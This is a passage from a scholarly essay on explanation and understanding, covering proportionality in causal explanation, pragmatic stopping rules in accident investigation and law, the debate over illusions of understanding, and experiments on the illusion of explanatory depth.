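The obvious repair, preferring a variable that covers more of the possible situations, rules out scarlet and cyan but also favors variables more general than red. Suppose this pigeon would also have pecked if someone had offered it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its brain. The most inclusive variable then combines all of these, and our explanation becomes that the pigeon pecked because one of the things that make it peck happened. Nearly every event could have come about in several ways, so the same problem arises for most explanations. Franklin-Hall says that explanations this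 general cause "explanatory hypoxia".

Woodward accepts that the scarlet and cyan case is a counterexample to his definition. Under his revised version, an explanation has a fault if it leaves out ways the effect depends on the cause. "Scarlet rather than cyan" is true, but it omits what the pigeon does when it sees crimson or green.

He rejects the catch-all explanation for a different reason. Colour and tickling are separate variables, because someone could tickle the pigeon while showing it any colour. Treating them as values of a single variable hides this. And if the pigeon pecked on this occasion only because it saw red, the fact that a tickle would also have made it peck explains nothing about why it did.

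I think the second part of this reply is stronger, even by Franklin-Hall's own account, which counts variables as distinct when every combination of their values is possible. But it requires us to know which variables are distinct before we apply proportionality, and that is the kind of extra constraint she was asking for. Strevens also imposes such a constraint, by not letting an explanation combine quite different causal processes under one abstract description.

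#### What proportionality leaves open

We can use Yablo's proportionality test to choose "red" over "scarlet" because these are less and more detailed descriptions of one thing, the colour of the card. We can't use it to decide whether to continue into the pigeon's eye and brain, because that is a choice between a whole and its parts. Franklin-Hall draws this distinction by comparing two explanations of a car's acceleration, one that mentions only the accelerator pedal and one that goes through the engine part by part. On Woodward's account, the second will always answer more questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

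Woodward also argues that a lower-level detail is irrelevant if changing it makes no difference once the higher-level facts are fixed. If the card is red, its shade does not affect whether the pigeon pecks. He adds that an explanation has to show how the outcome depends on its causes. It isn't enough that someone could derive the outcome from physics in principle. Richard Feynman helped create the theory that describes how electrons behave, yet in the mid-1950s he said he did not understand why some materials conduct electricity without resistance. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later won a Nobel Prize for explaining it.

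Whether a detail is irrelevant still depends on what we want to explain. If the pigeon pecks faster at brighter shades and we ask about its speed, the shade matters again. We therefore need van Fraassen's question before we can apply proportionality. Together they provide the most useful standard of the four, because the question defines which outcome and alternatives matter, and proportionality then removes detail that makes no difference to them.

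The idea of proportionality remains controversial. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (2023) calls it intuitive but difficult to state clearly and consistently. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* points out that people don't always follow it. They often say "smoking causes lung cancer" when they could say how much smoking it takes. The shorter claim is less exact, but a person deciding whether to start smoking may not need more detail.

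### Where accident investigators and lawyers stop

An accident report has to end, even though every cause in it had causes of its own. The Danish safety researcher Rasmussen, in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, says that finding the causes of an accident depends on a "pragmatic stop-rule". In a 1990 paper, he described how the rule varies with the purpose. Someone who just wants to make sense of the accident goes back until they reach a familiar kind of cause, such as a worn part. Someone who wants to assign responsibility goes back to a person who made a mistake and was in control of what they did. Someone who wants to prevent the next accident goes back to a cause they know how to fix.

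For the collision, these rules could lead to the drink, the driver and the lack of an automatic braking system, and all three may be correct. But an investigator may stop at a familiar cause and then treat the stopping point as a discovery about the accident. *Perspectives on Human Error* finds this pattern in aviation, industry, transport and medicine, where the search tends to end with the person closest to the accident who could have acted differently. Blaming one pilot does not make the aircraft safer if the next pilot faces the same confusing display.

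Lawyers have a rule for where to stop, which applies mainly when tracing causes backward. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in 1959 that when we trace the causes of harm, we usually go back as far as a free and deliberate human act and no further. If a man dies of arsenic poisoning, we ask how the arsenic got into his food. If someone put it there to kill him, we stop, and don't name the poisoner's unhappy childhood as the cause of death. When one person carelessly drops a cigarette in a forest and another deliberately pours petrol on the dying flames, we say the second person burned the forest down.

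Under this rule, we would probably trace the collision back to the decision to drink and drive, but not to the mother's death. If the other driver had disabled the brake lights in order to cause a crash, there would be two deliberate acts, and we could not choose between them by the rule alone. We also use the rule to settle who is responsible. A psychologist studying grief and alcohol has good reason to look further back than a court does.

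Most philosophers since John Stuart Mill have thought that only practical considerations like these can decide which of the many necessary factors we call causes and which we leave in the background. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, thinks the choice can instead be principled, based on a trade-off between how abstract an explanation is and how stable it is (how far it would still hold if circumstances changed). She applies the idea to examples from biology.

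### Are incomplete explanations illusions?

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay by Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, was published in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior* with a series of replies. Much of the disagreement is about which standard of completeness to use. The essay argues that scientists rarely if ever understand anything completely, and that they usually have the illusion of understanding more than they do. It deliberately leaves words such as "understanding" and "explanation" vague, but roughly takes understanding to be a person's account of the causes of something. It lists nine overlapping kinds of illusion, including the illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that experts fully understand what we don't, and the belief that we know the cause of something because a model predicts it well.

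Isaac Newton is one of the essay's best examples of the last kind. In the 1690s someone asked him which of three dice outcomes was most likely. He calculated the answer correctly, but the reason he gave for it was wrong and would have led to wrong answers in slightly different problems. Calculating the answer correctly was no evidence that he understood why it was right.

Heck agrees that all explanations are incomplete, but denies that this makes them illusions. He would keep the word for cases such as scientists who ignore evidence against their explanation or don't realise how limited its scope is. *Don't forget the world outside the lab* (Bachmann, van Maanen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common example of limited scope being overlooked, in which researchers overestimate how far their results apply outside controlled laboratory conditions. A physicist who uses Newton's law of gravitation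 and knows where it fails has an incomplete explanation, but no illusion about it. Heck's view seems right to me, because if we call every incomplete explanation an illusion, we can no longer use the word to distinguish this physicist from one who thinks the law has no exceptions.

In *What Understanding Is For*, Motz, Magliano and colleagues (2026) reject causal completeness as a standard for understanding. They study how people understand texts, a field where researchers spent the early 1990s debating which inferences a reader has to make. The debate turned out to have no general answer, because it depends on what the reader is reading for. Motz and colleagues argue that scientific understanding is likewise good or bad relative to a purpose. They also distinguish two meanings of "partial understanding". It can mean that someone's understanding doesn't support the conclusions they want to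 draw, which is a fair criticism that the person can act on. It can also mean that the person doesn't know all the causes, which is true of everyone.

*Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* (Haaf, Cruz and Giacobello, 2026) gives a good example of the difference. A researcher may use a statistical program correctly without understanding its algorithm, as long as they know its assumptions and limits. To write a new program, they would need to know much more. Haaf and colleagues also ask what the supposed illusions depart from. A scientist could be wrong about the true explanation or about how uncertain it is, and the essay doesn't specify which.

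Kellen and Spektor (2026) go further in *Scientific Misunderstanding*, arguing that the essay gives no way to distinguish having an illusion from "simply being wrong". In their view, Newton may just have made a first attempt that others could correct. They also object to treating more mechanical detail as greater depth. The essay describes four hypothetical scientists who study how monarch butterflies migrate, one of whom works on the molecules involved, and raises the question of which account is deeper. Kellen and Spektor reply that the butterfly migrates, not its molecules, and that explaining what makes an ability possible is different from explaining the ability.

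#### A disagreement about schoolchildren's weight

The dispute is sharpest over a puzzle that the statistician Frederic Lord published in 1967. A school weighs its pupils at the beginning and end of the year to see what effect its food has had. The boys' average weight is the same as before, and so is the girls'. One statistician finds no sign of an effect. Another compares boys and girls who started at the same weight and concludes that the boys gained more.

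Here is how this can happen, using invented numbers. Suppose that boys average 70 kilograms and girls 60, that weights are equally spread in both groups, and that the correlation between first and second weights is 0.6. A pupil's expected second weight is then the group average plus 0.6 times the pupil's first distance from it. A boy who starts at 65 kilograms is light for a boy, so we should expect him to gain two kilograms and end at 67, while a girl who starts at 65 is heavy for a girl, so we should expect her to lose two and end at 63. Neither group's average has changed.

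Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil side with the first statistician, as Lord did. They point out that the second statistician's method gives the opposite result when run backwards. Among pupils who weigh 65 kilograms at the end of the year, the boys started at 67 on average and the girls at 63, so the girls now seem to have gained more. They take the long argument among respected statisticians over this puzzle as evidence that even a simple method is hard to understand. Kellen and Spektor think the two statisticians are answering different questions, one about the groups as they are and the other about pupils with the same starting weight. In their view, both answers can be correct and it is a mistake to expect them to agree.

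This is van Fraassen's point again, and it removes the apparent contradiction, but a statistician may still have had an illusion of understanding. One who answered one question while believing they had answered the other would have misjudged their own understanding, even if every calculation was correct.

#### What each side needs to show

That also suggests how Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil could answer the objection that having an illusion is the same as being wrong. An illusion of understanding is a mistake about one's own understanding. A person may be wrong about the world but realistic about how little they understand it, or right about the world for the wrong reason, as Newton was with the dice. Some of the nine kinds fit this definition well, but the belief that causes are simple to describe could be an ordinary mistake about causes.

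To show that such illusions are common, the essay would need evidence of how well scientists judge their own understanding. It offers historical cases and puzzles that experts find difficult, but concedes that it is "unclear" how aware individual scientists are of the problem. A stronger test would be to ask scientists what their explanation covers and which new cases it should handle, and then try it on those cases. If they regularly claimed too much, Heck would have to accept that there was an illusion even in his narrower sense. If they usually knew the limits of their explanations, the essay would have shown only that science is incomplete.

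Anyone who judges understanding by its purpose needs to state that purpose before looking at the explanation, because almost any explanation is adequate for something. In Lord's school, a statistician who wants to predict pupils' weights at the end of next year may understand the data well enough if the predictions succeed. That understanding is not enough to explain how the food affected the pupils, because they all ate the same food, so there is no comparison group.

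## How understanding of function is mistaken for understanding of mechanism

The hypothesis is that people asked how well they understand a thing's mechanism judge by what they know of its use. When an experimenter asks people how well they understand how a ballpoint pen works, for example, they can most easily check whether they know what to do with one. Checking whether they know what makes the ink come out evenly takes longer, and most people have never needed to. Zemla and Corral compare this to attribute substitution, in which a person faced with a hard question answers an easier one instead. It is one form of level confusion, and concerns only the first step down, from what the whole thing does to how its parts do it.

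The substitution could happen in two ways. People may think the question is about use, and accurately rate how well they know how to use the pen. Or they may know the question is about the mechanism but still judge by their knowledge of how to use the pen, because that comes to mind first and makes the whole pen feel familiar. Only in the second case are they wrong about their own understanding. A clearer question should prevent the first mistake but may not prevent the second.

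Questions that begin with "why" are ambiguous in a similar way. The psychologist Deborah Kelemen found that young schoolchildren tended to agree that rocks are pointy so that animals won't sit on them. Joo, Yousif and Keil later gave people questions such as why a certain dinosaur had such a long tail, and asked what the questioner "really wanted to know". People took questions about artefacts to be about function and questions about non-living natural things to be about something else, with mixed results for animals. Some of those who seemed to hold mistaken beliefs about purpose may therefore have given a sensible answer to a different question from the one intended.

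If the hypothesis is right, the illusion should be larger for things that have a function than for things that don't. People should rate their understanding lower at first if the question mentions a device's parts, and their ratings should then fall less after they try to explain it. Reminding people of mechanisms should lower their ratings even when the question stays the same, while reminding them of functions should change little, since they would already be thinking of functions. And someone who knows a thing's mechanism better than its function should give a higher rating when reminded of the mechanism. Zemla and Corral's example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek geared device whose exact purpose is still uncertain, but such cases are too rare to be very useful in an experiment.

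### Tides, procedures and visible parts

Rozenblit and Keil found a somewhat larger illusion for devices than for natural phenomena, which fits the first prediction, but the p-value for the difference was just under 0.07. If there were no real difference, chance alone would produce one at least this large in nearly 7 per cent of experiments, and psychologists usually require less than 5 per cent. The illusion for tides and earthquakes must also have another source, because people can't get it from knowing what tides and earthquakes are for.

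But the comparison may underestimate the confusion. A tide has no purpose, but anyone can see that it rises and falls about twice a day, and a person who has watched it for years may mistake this knowledge for an understanding of why it happens. The comparison therefore tests whether people confuse mechanism with purpose, but not whether they confuse mechanism with familiar behaviour, which both devices and tides have.

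Procedures should produce little confusion of either kind, because someone who knows the steps for cooking pasta knows nearly everything they would be asked to explain. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) compared people's ratings of their understanding of devices and procedures in a study of 163 people, most of them students. Average ratings for a zip, a sewing machine and a tachometer fell from about 2.6 to 2.2 after participants tried to explain them. Ratings for tying a tie, cooking pasta and driving between two German cities stayed near 4.3. The hypothesis predicts this difference, but it could also arise because explanations of devices have no clear end point or because people have little practice giving them. A recipe has a clear last step, and people explain recipes to one another quite often.

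Rozenblit and Keil found higher first ratings for devices with more visible parts, which seems to count against the hypothesis. Much of a bicycle's mechanism is visible, so it ought to remind people of what they don't know and get low ratings. Such devices may simply be easier to understand, but people can see the parts without knowing how they fit together. Zemla and Corral cite a study by Rebecca Lawson in which most people, including many experts, could not correctly draw or identify the positions of a bicycle's pedals, chain and frame.

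### Asking about the parts

The most direct test is to make the question clearer. In 2010, Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and Jeffrey Zemla asked some people how well they understood how a ballpoint pen works, and others how well they understood how its parts enable it to work. According to Zemla and Corral, those asked about the parts gave lower ratings, and their ratings changed less from the first to the second.

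Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested the same idea by changing the instructions. They told some of their 83 participants to rate how deeply they understood the "physical-mechanical workings" of 15 devices, and gave the others Rozenblit and Keil's original wording. Everyone then explained the zip and the air pump. Ratings fell less from the first to the third under the new instructions, by 0.52 standard deviations for the zip and 0.73 for the pump, and the illusion disappeared for the pump.

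All the participants had first studied the usual training examples. If these examples settled which kind of understanding to rate, as Zemla and Corral later argued, the new instructions should have made no difference. At least some people seem to see the examples and still rate something else, so part of the usual fall in ratings probably comes from a change in what they are rating.

The size of the effect is much less certain. The degrees of freedom that Silk-Eglit and Kurtz report imply that about 65 people rated each device, and that the combined analysis treated one person's ratings of the zip and the pump as if they came from two people. This makes the combined result look more precise than it is. The separate results for each device avoid this problem, but they come from only two devices and fairly small groups.

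Silk-Eglit and Kurtz also asked some participants to list things similar to each device before explaining it, hoping that the comparison would bring its mechanism to mind and improve their explanations. But for the zip, people listed buttons, Velcro and staples, which all "hold things together", and very rarely mentioned how they do it. Their ratings then fell further than those of people who had only described what the device looked like. The researchers suggest that the comparison may have made people aware of how much they were leaving out. Judging by the lists, people also seem to think mainly of a zip's function when they consider what it is like.

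### Abstract and concrete thinking

Alter and colleagues proposed a more general cause, that people overrate their understanding when they think abstractly, about purposes and the overall picture, rather than concretely, about details. In one experiment, they asked people either why they do ordinary things, such as driving a car or getting dressed, to encourage abstract thinking, or how they do them, to encourage concrete thinking. Participants then rated their understanding of devices and explained how they work.

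The groups differed in the size of the illusion but not in their first ratings. Since the illusion is the first rating minus the second, most of the difference must have come from the second ratings. This is a problem for the function hypothesis, according to which the error is in the first ratings. Zemla and Corral suggest that describing how to drive a car brings to mind a procedure rather than the workings of an engine, and that the training example may have established what the scale meant before anyone used it. The first suggestion is plausible, and it would mean that the experiment didn't test the function hypothesis. The second is harder to accept given Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's result.

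Körner and colleagues looked for the same link between abstract thinking and the illusion. They tested whether people who feel powerful think more abstractly and therefore have a larger illusion. They ran three studies with 607 participants in total and measured abstract thinking in the second and third. For each of 25 actions, participants chose between two descriptions. For example, they could describe "making a list" as "getting organized", which is more abstract, or as "writing things down".

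In the second study, with 202 participants, the correlation between abstract thinking and the fall in ratings was −0.07. In the third, with 242, it was between −0.04 and 0.04. Studies of this size would probably have detected a correlation of 0.2, but could easily have missed one of 0.1. They also measured a habit or passing state of mind, whereas Alter and colleagues had tried to change how people were thinking.

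Körner and colleagues then ran a p-curve analysis on six statistical tests from the 2010 paper and found no evidence of a real effect. A p-curve shows how the p-values of significant results are distributed. If an effect is real, many of these values should be far below 0.05. If researchers have mainly reported the analyses that happened to succeed, the values will tend to lie closer to 0.05. Six values are few for this method, and it can't identify which of the results are unreliable. But together with the two new studies, the analysis makes abstract thinking a doubtful explanation of the illusion.

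This doesn't count much against the function hypothesis. Someone can think very concretely about a sewing machine, down to which knob sets the stitch length, and still be thinking only about how to use it.

### Explaining a policy or giving reasons for supporting it

If people first rate their understanding of a thing by how well they know what it is for, then talking about its purpose should not change their rating, and explaining its mechanism should lower it. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, made a similar comparison with government policies, such as a flat tax and a higher retirement age. In their first experiment, 198 people rated their understanding at 3.82 on average before explaining how a policy works and 3.45 afterwards. In the second, 47 people explained how policies work, while 65 gave reasons for their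 position on them.

Ratings of understanding fell in both groups, but more among participants who explained how the policies work than among those who listed reasons for their position. Zemla and Corral write that listing reasons did not reduce understanding, but Fernbach and colleagues report a small, statistically significant fall, which came from participants who could give no reason. This suggests that people lower their rating when they fail at whatever task the experimenter sets, and that explaining a mechanism may lower ratings further because more people fail at it.

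It is also an imperfect test of function against mechanism. A reason for supporting a flat tax can be a value or a feeling, and doesn't have to mention what the tax is for. The experimenters also asked how well participants understood the "impact" of each policy, which could mean the policy's results as well as how it produces them.

Fernbach and colleagues are better known for finding that people held less extreme positions after explaining how a policy works. Later researchers could not reproduce it. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, ran three replications with 306, 405 and 343 participants and found that positions did not become more moderate. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, found that positions were more extreme when people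 set out their understanding of a policy. FORRT's online record of replications lists both attempts as failures in its entry *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*.

The failures to replicate concern people's political views more than their sense of understanding. Participants in Crawford and Ruscio's replications rated their understanding lower after explaining a policy's mechanism, but this confirms only that the illusion exists for policies. The function hypothesis is supported only if ratings also fall less when people give reasons, and the best evidence for this is still the original experiment, which had 112 participants.

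### Showing the parts, or asking about something else

All the experiments so far asked people to explain something, or at least trained them on what a good explanation contains. Zemla and Corral did neither. They asked students to rate how well they understood how each of 41 devices works, from a car to a stapler, with answers ranging from "not at all" to "extremely well". The groups differed only in what appeared with the question.

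| Group | What appeared with each device | Participants | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, whole | A picture of the complete device | 165 | 5.37 |
| Experiment 1, parts | A picture with its parts exposed | 164 | 4.22 |
| Experiment 2, control | Nothing | 135 | 5.11 |
| Experiment 2, function | A true-or-false statement about what something else is for | 125 | 5.10 |
| Experiment 2, mechanism | A true-or-false statement about how something else works | 121 | 4.84 |

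In the first experiment, people who saw devices with their parts exposed, such as a stapler in six pieces or a car with its bonnet open, rated their understanding more than a point lower than people who saw the same devices whole. The difference held for every one of the 41 devices except a spray bottle, and it was large, at more than one standard deviation of participants' average ratings. Because both groups saw the same devices, the difference could not have come from some devices being more complex than others, which bears on Rozenblit and Keil's finding about visible parts.

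The two findings are still compatible. The visible parts Rozenblit and Keil describe are those people see in ordinary use, like a bicycle chain going round. The pictures mostly showed parts that people never see, lying still and sometimes disconnected. Seeing parts at work may make people feel that they understand a device, while seeing unfamiliar parts lying still may make them doubt it.

Zemla and Corral consider this second possibility themselves. A person who opens a stapler and finds a spring they had never thought about has learned that their understanding of it was incomplete, and may reasonably lower their rating even if they had not been thinking about function beforehand. The pictures also varied in quality, with some showing the parts neatly arranged and others showing a mess.

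The second experiment removed the pictures, so participants learned nothing about the devices. Each rating came with an unrelated statement to mark as true or false. Some statements were about function, such as that people use alarm clocks in order to wake up on time, and others were about mechanism, such as that scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. Half of the statements were false, and nobody told participants which.

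The mechanism group gave lower ratings than the function group for 36 of the 41 devices, and lower ratings than the control group for 35. The difference was only about a quarter of a point, or 0.28 standard deviations, but it fits the predictions well. Thinking about mechanisms lowered ratings, while thinking about functions left them no different from those of the control group, which saw no statements. People may therefore think of function by default, although Zemla and Corral warn against concluding much from the absence of a difference.

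Another possible explanation is that the statements about mechanism were harder. Almost everyone knows what an alarm clock is for, but someone unsure about scars, serotonin and 40 more statements of the same kind may feel less knowledgeable in general and lower every rating. The same may have happened to Fernbach and colleagues' participants who could give no reason for their position.

A general loss of confidence should have affected all devices about equally, but Zemla and Corral report that devices whose ratings differed more between the groups in the first experiment also tended to differ more in the second. The correlation is only 0.32, however, so the differences in one experiment account for about a tenth of the variation in the other. They suggest giving people difficult maths problems instead. If ratings of staplers and kites then fell just as far, mechanism would have little to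 do with the drop.

They also gave participants short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, soup and crackers together cost $4.50, and the soup costs $4 more than the crackers. Many people answer that the crackers cost 50 cents, but the correct answer is 25 cents. If people overrate their understanding because they accept the first answer that comes to mind, those who resist the tempting answer in the puzzles should give lower ratings. They did in the first experiment, but not in the second.

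Both experiments show that a reminder of mechanism lowers people's ratings. But the students never had to explain a device, so neither experiment measured what they knew or can show that the lower ratings were more accurate.

### When irrelevant detail makes an explanation seem better

People can also make the opposite mistake, giving an explanation credit for mentioning a lower level when the detail explains nothing. In 2008 Deena Weisberg, Keil and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of findings in psychology. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that they have trouble taking the point of view of someone who doesn't know it. A bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only repeats the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans had linked the effect to circuits in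 the frontal lobe. This added nothing to either explanation, since any mental process involves some part of the brain.

On a scale from −3 to 3, people without training in neuroscience rated the bad explanations −0.73 on average without the brain scans and 0.16 with them. They rated the good explanations about 0.9 either way. Students taking a neuroscience course were also swayed. Experts were not, and they rated good explanations lower when the explanations included irrelevant neuroscience.

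The added neuroscience also made the explanations longer, and people prefer longer explanations. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins separated the effects of length and neuroscience in a 2015 study of 322 people and found that each mattered independently. In a further experiment, plain mentions of the brain worked as well as technical terms, so the appeal didn't depend on jargon.

The effect isn't limited to the brain either. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) took explanations of findings from six sciences, from physics to the social sciences, and added irrelevant information from a more fundamental field. An explanation in biology might mention chemistry, and one in social science might mention psychology. People found these explanations more satisfying than ones that stayed within a single science. This suggests that they treat moving to a lower level as progress without checking whether that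 level is relevant to the question.

This can be reconciled with Zemla and Corral's results, in which lower-level detail reduced people's sense of understanding. A picture of a dismantled stapler shows people the parts, but they have to work out what the parts do. A sentence about the frontal lobe is presented as the answer to a question, so a reader who doesn't notice that it is irrelevant may feel that the lower level has now been explained. Ikeda and colleagues found a similar effect on people's ratings of their own understanding, which were higher when an explanation in neuroscience came with images of brain activity than when it came with a bar graph of the same information.

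People also differ in how much they like detail. Zemla and Corral cite another study by Fernbach and colleagues in which more detailed explanations increased the sense of understanding only among people who enjoy thinking hard.

The order of an explanation may also matter. In 2023, McCarthy and Keil found that people prefer to hear what something is for before they hear how it works. This preference is sensible, because one has to know what a brake does before one can tell which of its parts matter. But function is usually easier to understand than mechanism, and a listener who already feels satisfied after hearing the function may pay less attention to the mechanism.

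### How much of the illusion this explains

Rozenblit and Keil called the confusion a small factor in overconfidence about devices, while Silk-Eglit and Kurtz thought it explained a large part of the illusion. The experiments support an estimate between these two. Clearer instructions considerably reduced the fall in ratings, though the evidence comes from two devices and a small sample. In Zemla and Corral's study, unrelated statements about mechanisms lowered ratings by about a quarter of a point, similar to the 0.25-point fall in Körner and colleagues' second study after people tried to explain a zip and a toilet. The similarity is only suggestive, because Zemla and Corral's students had no training with the scale and started from much higher ratings.

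Confusing function with mechanism is probably one of the main causes of the illusion of understanding for devices. For tides and earthquakes, it can explain the illusion only if it is defined more broadly, as mistaking familiarity with what something does for knowledge of how it does it. Nobody seems to have tested that broader version separately.

The experiments also tested only the step from the whole device to its parts. Rozenblit and Keil's example of the car brake has several more steps, and a driver who understands the pads and the disc may still overestimate what they know about friction. They could again mistake function for mechanism, because knowing that the pad is there to grip the disc may feel like knowing how it grips.

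## Why it is hard to tell how complete one's own explanation is

A driver can overrate their understanding of how a brake works even if they never confuse that with what it does. To rate their understanding accurately, they would have to compare what they know with everything a full explanation would contain. The question "How does a brake work?" doesn't list those contents, and someone who could list them all would already have most of the explanation.

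A question about a capital city takes one name, so people know when their answer is complete, even if it is wrong. Many people would confidently say, for example, that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Someone explaining how a brake works may think of the pads and then the fluid, but cannot tell whether a third part is missing. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, notes that people who try to explain a lock, a flush toilet or a bicycle may produce only one or two correct components.

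Before they try to explain something, people have to judge by other signs how well they understand it. Memory research reviewed by Gaviria and Corredor suggests that people judge what they know from cues, such as how easily something comes to mind, or from beliefs about memory that may be false, rather than by searching their memory thoroughly. In one experiment, people who had come to believe that the colour of words affected how they saw them changed their predictions of what they would remember, but the colour didn't affect what they remembered. For explanations in particular, Keil has suggested that people mistake recognising what kind of process is at work for being able to explain it. For example, someone who knows which natural disasters go with climate change may assume that they understand how greenhouse gases trap heat.

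### A signal to stop searching

Ylikoski reports Keil's view that people rely on their sense of understanding to decide both when to stop searching and whether to act. They are confident enough to try something when they feel they understand it, and otherwise tend to leave it alone. For example, a cyclist who feels they understand the brakes will tighten the cable themselves instead of taking the bicycle to a shop. Mistakes usually do little harm, because the cyclist soon finds out whether the repair worked. The feeling of understanding is also pleasant, which gives people a reason to find things out.

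In five studies published in 2022, Emily Liquin and Tania Lombrozo tested what this feeling depends on. People found an explanation more satisfying when they thought they had learned something useful from it. But satisfaction was at best weakly related to how well they did when tested on what they had learned. People also found irrelevant detail from a lower level appealing, such as a mention of the brain in an explanation of behaviour, because they believed they had learned more.

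They also found that people who were more satisfied with an explanation were more curious about related questions. So satisfaction may lead people to stop pursuing the question they asked and want to ask another, rather than end their inquiry altogether. It is still a poor guide to completeness, because it depends on how much people think they have learned and doesn't indicate how much is left.

### Facts, procedures and film plots

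If the lack of a standard causes the illusion, the illusion should be smaller for knowledge that comes with one. Rozenblit and Keil repeated their experiment with facts such as capital cities, procedures such as making an international phone call, and the plots of films. According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's summary, the illusion was absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and films than for devices. Körner and colleagues later compared devices and procedures, and their results are consistent with this.

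The order roughly fits. A phone call has a last step, and the caller knows they have left out nothing important when the other phone rings. A film has a last scene, but there is no set amount of the plot that a retelling should include. An explanation of a device has no last step and no set amount of detail. The small drop for capitals must have another cause, probably that people are sometimes sure of a wrong name.

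But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the end state. People also have more practice retelling films than explaining locks, and naming a capital city involves no levels of explanation to confuse. Any of the causes Rozenblit and Keil proposed could therefore produce much the same order.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tried instructions that told people to rate their knowledge of the mechanism, and the results give a further reason to doubt that explanations are special. People asked about a country's capital are unlikely to rate the wrong kind of knowledge. If clearer instructions left only a small illusion for many devices, as they did for the zip and the pump combined, most of the gap between explanations and facts might come from an ambiguous question. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz didn't test facts under these instructions, so we don't know how much of the gap would have closed.

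The finding about films is also less secure now. Meyers's (2024) doctoral thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, found the illusion for the plots of familiar films, but again not for common procedures. When Meyers put procedures on the same list as other things, the illusion disappeared altogether. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of an indeterminate end state, because how a zip works is no more definite a question when it appears next to a recipe. Perhaps the easy items restored people's confidence, in which case the ratings depend on mood as well as on the question.

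### What people think they left out

The most direct evidence that completeness matters comes from *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation* (Wilson and Marsh, 2023). In the study, 51 students rated their understanding of ten devices, explained five of them and rated those five again. Their average rating fell from 4.23 to 3.54. The students then estimated what percentage of the possible information they had included in each explanation and what percentage of it was accurate. They also said whether they had included the big, important parts and the small details, and whether those were correct. Two other people counted the causal links in each explanation, or places where one part acts on another.

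Ratings fell further when students thought their explanation was less complete, with every ten percentage points of difference going with an extra fall of about a quarter of a point. Missing big parts and having fewer causal links also predicted a larger fall. Neither missing small details nor doubts about accuracy made a difference. People therefore seem to lower their ratings because they notice that something is missing, and much less because they think they have said something false. This is what one would expect if they had failed to foresee how incomplete their explanation would be.

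The students answered the questions about completeness after giving all their second ratings. Wilson and Marsh acknowledge that a student who had just lowered a rating may have called the explanation incomplete to be consistent. This is less likely to have affected the count of causal links, because other people did the counting.

On average, students thought they had produced 43 per cent of the possible information, but a person who doesn't know how a car's ignition works can't know what 100 per cent would be. They may have relied on a feeling again, this time about how much they had struggled. The instructions may also have helped them judge. After giving their first rating and before writing, students read instructions to go from the first step to the last and tell "as complete a story as you can, with no gaps". This partly supplied the standard that the first question lacked, so some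 of the fall in ratings may come from reading the instructions.

Some people evidently expect an explanation to require more than they then find it does. For the zip, 16 per cent of students raised their rating and 65 per cent lowered it. For the flush toilet, 31 per cent raised it and 39 per cent lowered it, and the average did not change reliably.

### Explaining one thing and doubting another

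In the first of three experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 people rated how well they understood six devices, explained one, and then rated all six again. Ratings also fell for the five devices they had not explained, so someone who had explained a zip claimed to know less about helicopters too. The drop did not depend on how similar people thought two devices were. The experiments tested an assumption in most accounts of the illusion, that a person who tries to explain a zip discovers a gap in their knowledge of zips specifically.

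In the third experiment, 264 people rated their understanding of a zip, a speedometer, snow, earthquakes, trade with China and immigration. Ratings again fell for things people hadn't explained. People who explained the speedometer or snow rated their understanding of that item higher afterwards, but lowered their ratings of everything else. Only about 20 people explained each item, so these two results could easily be due to chance. If they are real, people can come to doubt their understanding of other things without feeling that they have failed to explain one.

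Wilson and Marsh (2024), in *The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment*, found that people's ratings of their own understanding fell further for devices they had not explained than for those they had. The 69 participants explained six household devices, rerating each one immediately after explaining it, and then rerated the six they had not explained. This order may account for the difference, because participants had struggled through six explanations before rerating the unexplained devices, but only one before rerating the first device they explained.

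People's sense of a particular gap still seems to matter. In the same study, an explanation that seemed incomplete or contained few causal links predicted a larger fall in the rating for the device it was about. The quality of people's explanations did not reliably predict how far their other ratings fell, although the sample was small enough to miss a moderate relationship. Meyers had ChatGPT grade explanations and found a similar pattern. The more people's first rating exceeded the quality of their explanation, the further the rating fell, but only for the item they had explained. He concludes that a failed explanation reveals gaps in what a person knows about one thing and, for a while, makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things.

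This spreading doubt is compatible with an indeterminate end state, although it seems to count against the idea that people discover a particular gap. A person who finds that a zip takes more explaining than they expected has learned something about explanations in general, and may reasonably expect the same of a helicopter. This would give them no reason to doubt that they know a simple fact, such as the capital of Peru.

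The one available result goes against this idea. In an unpublished study that Meyers and colleagues describe, Scott Roeder and Leif Nelson found that explaining how to boil an egg could lower people's ratings of other things by a similar amount. Boiling an egg has a clear last step, so explaining it shouldn't teach anyone that explanations go on longer than they seem to. A general loss of confidence fits this result better.

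### Would the ratings have fallen anyway?

Some critics suspect that the fall in ratings is just regression to the mean, the tendency for extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones because chance helped to produce the extremes. Wilson describes how this could lower ratings in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*. For example, a person who rates their understanding of a zip at 7 partly by mistake will probably choose a lower number next time.

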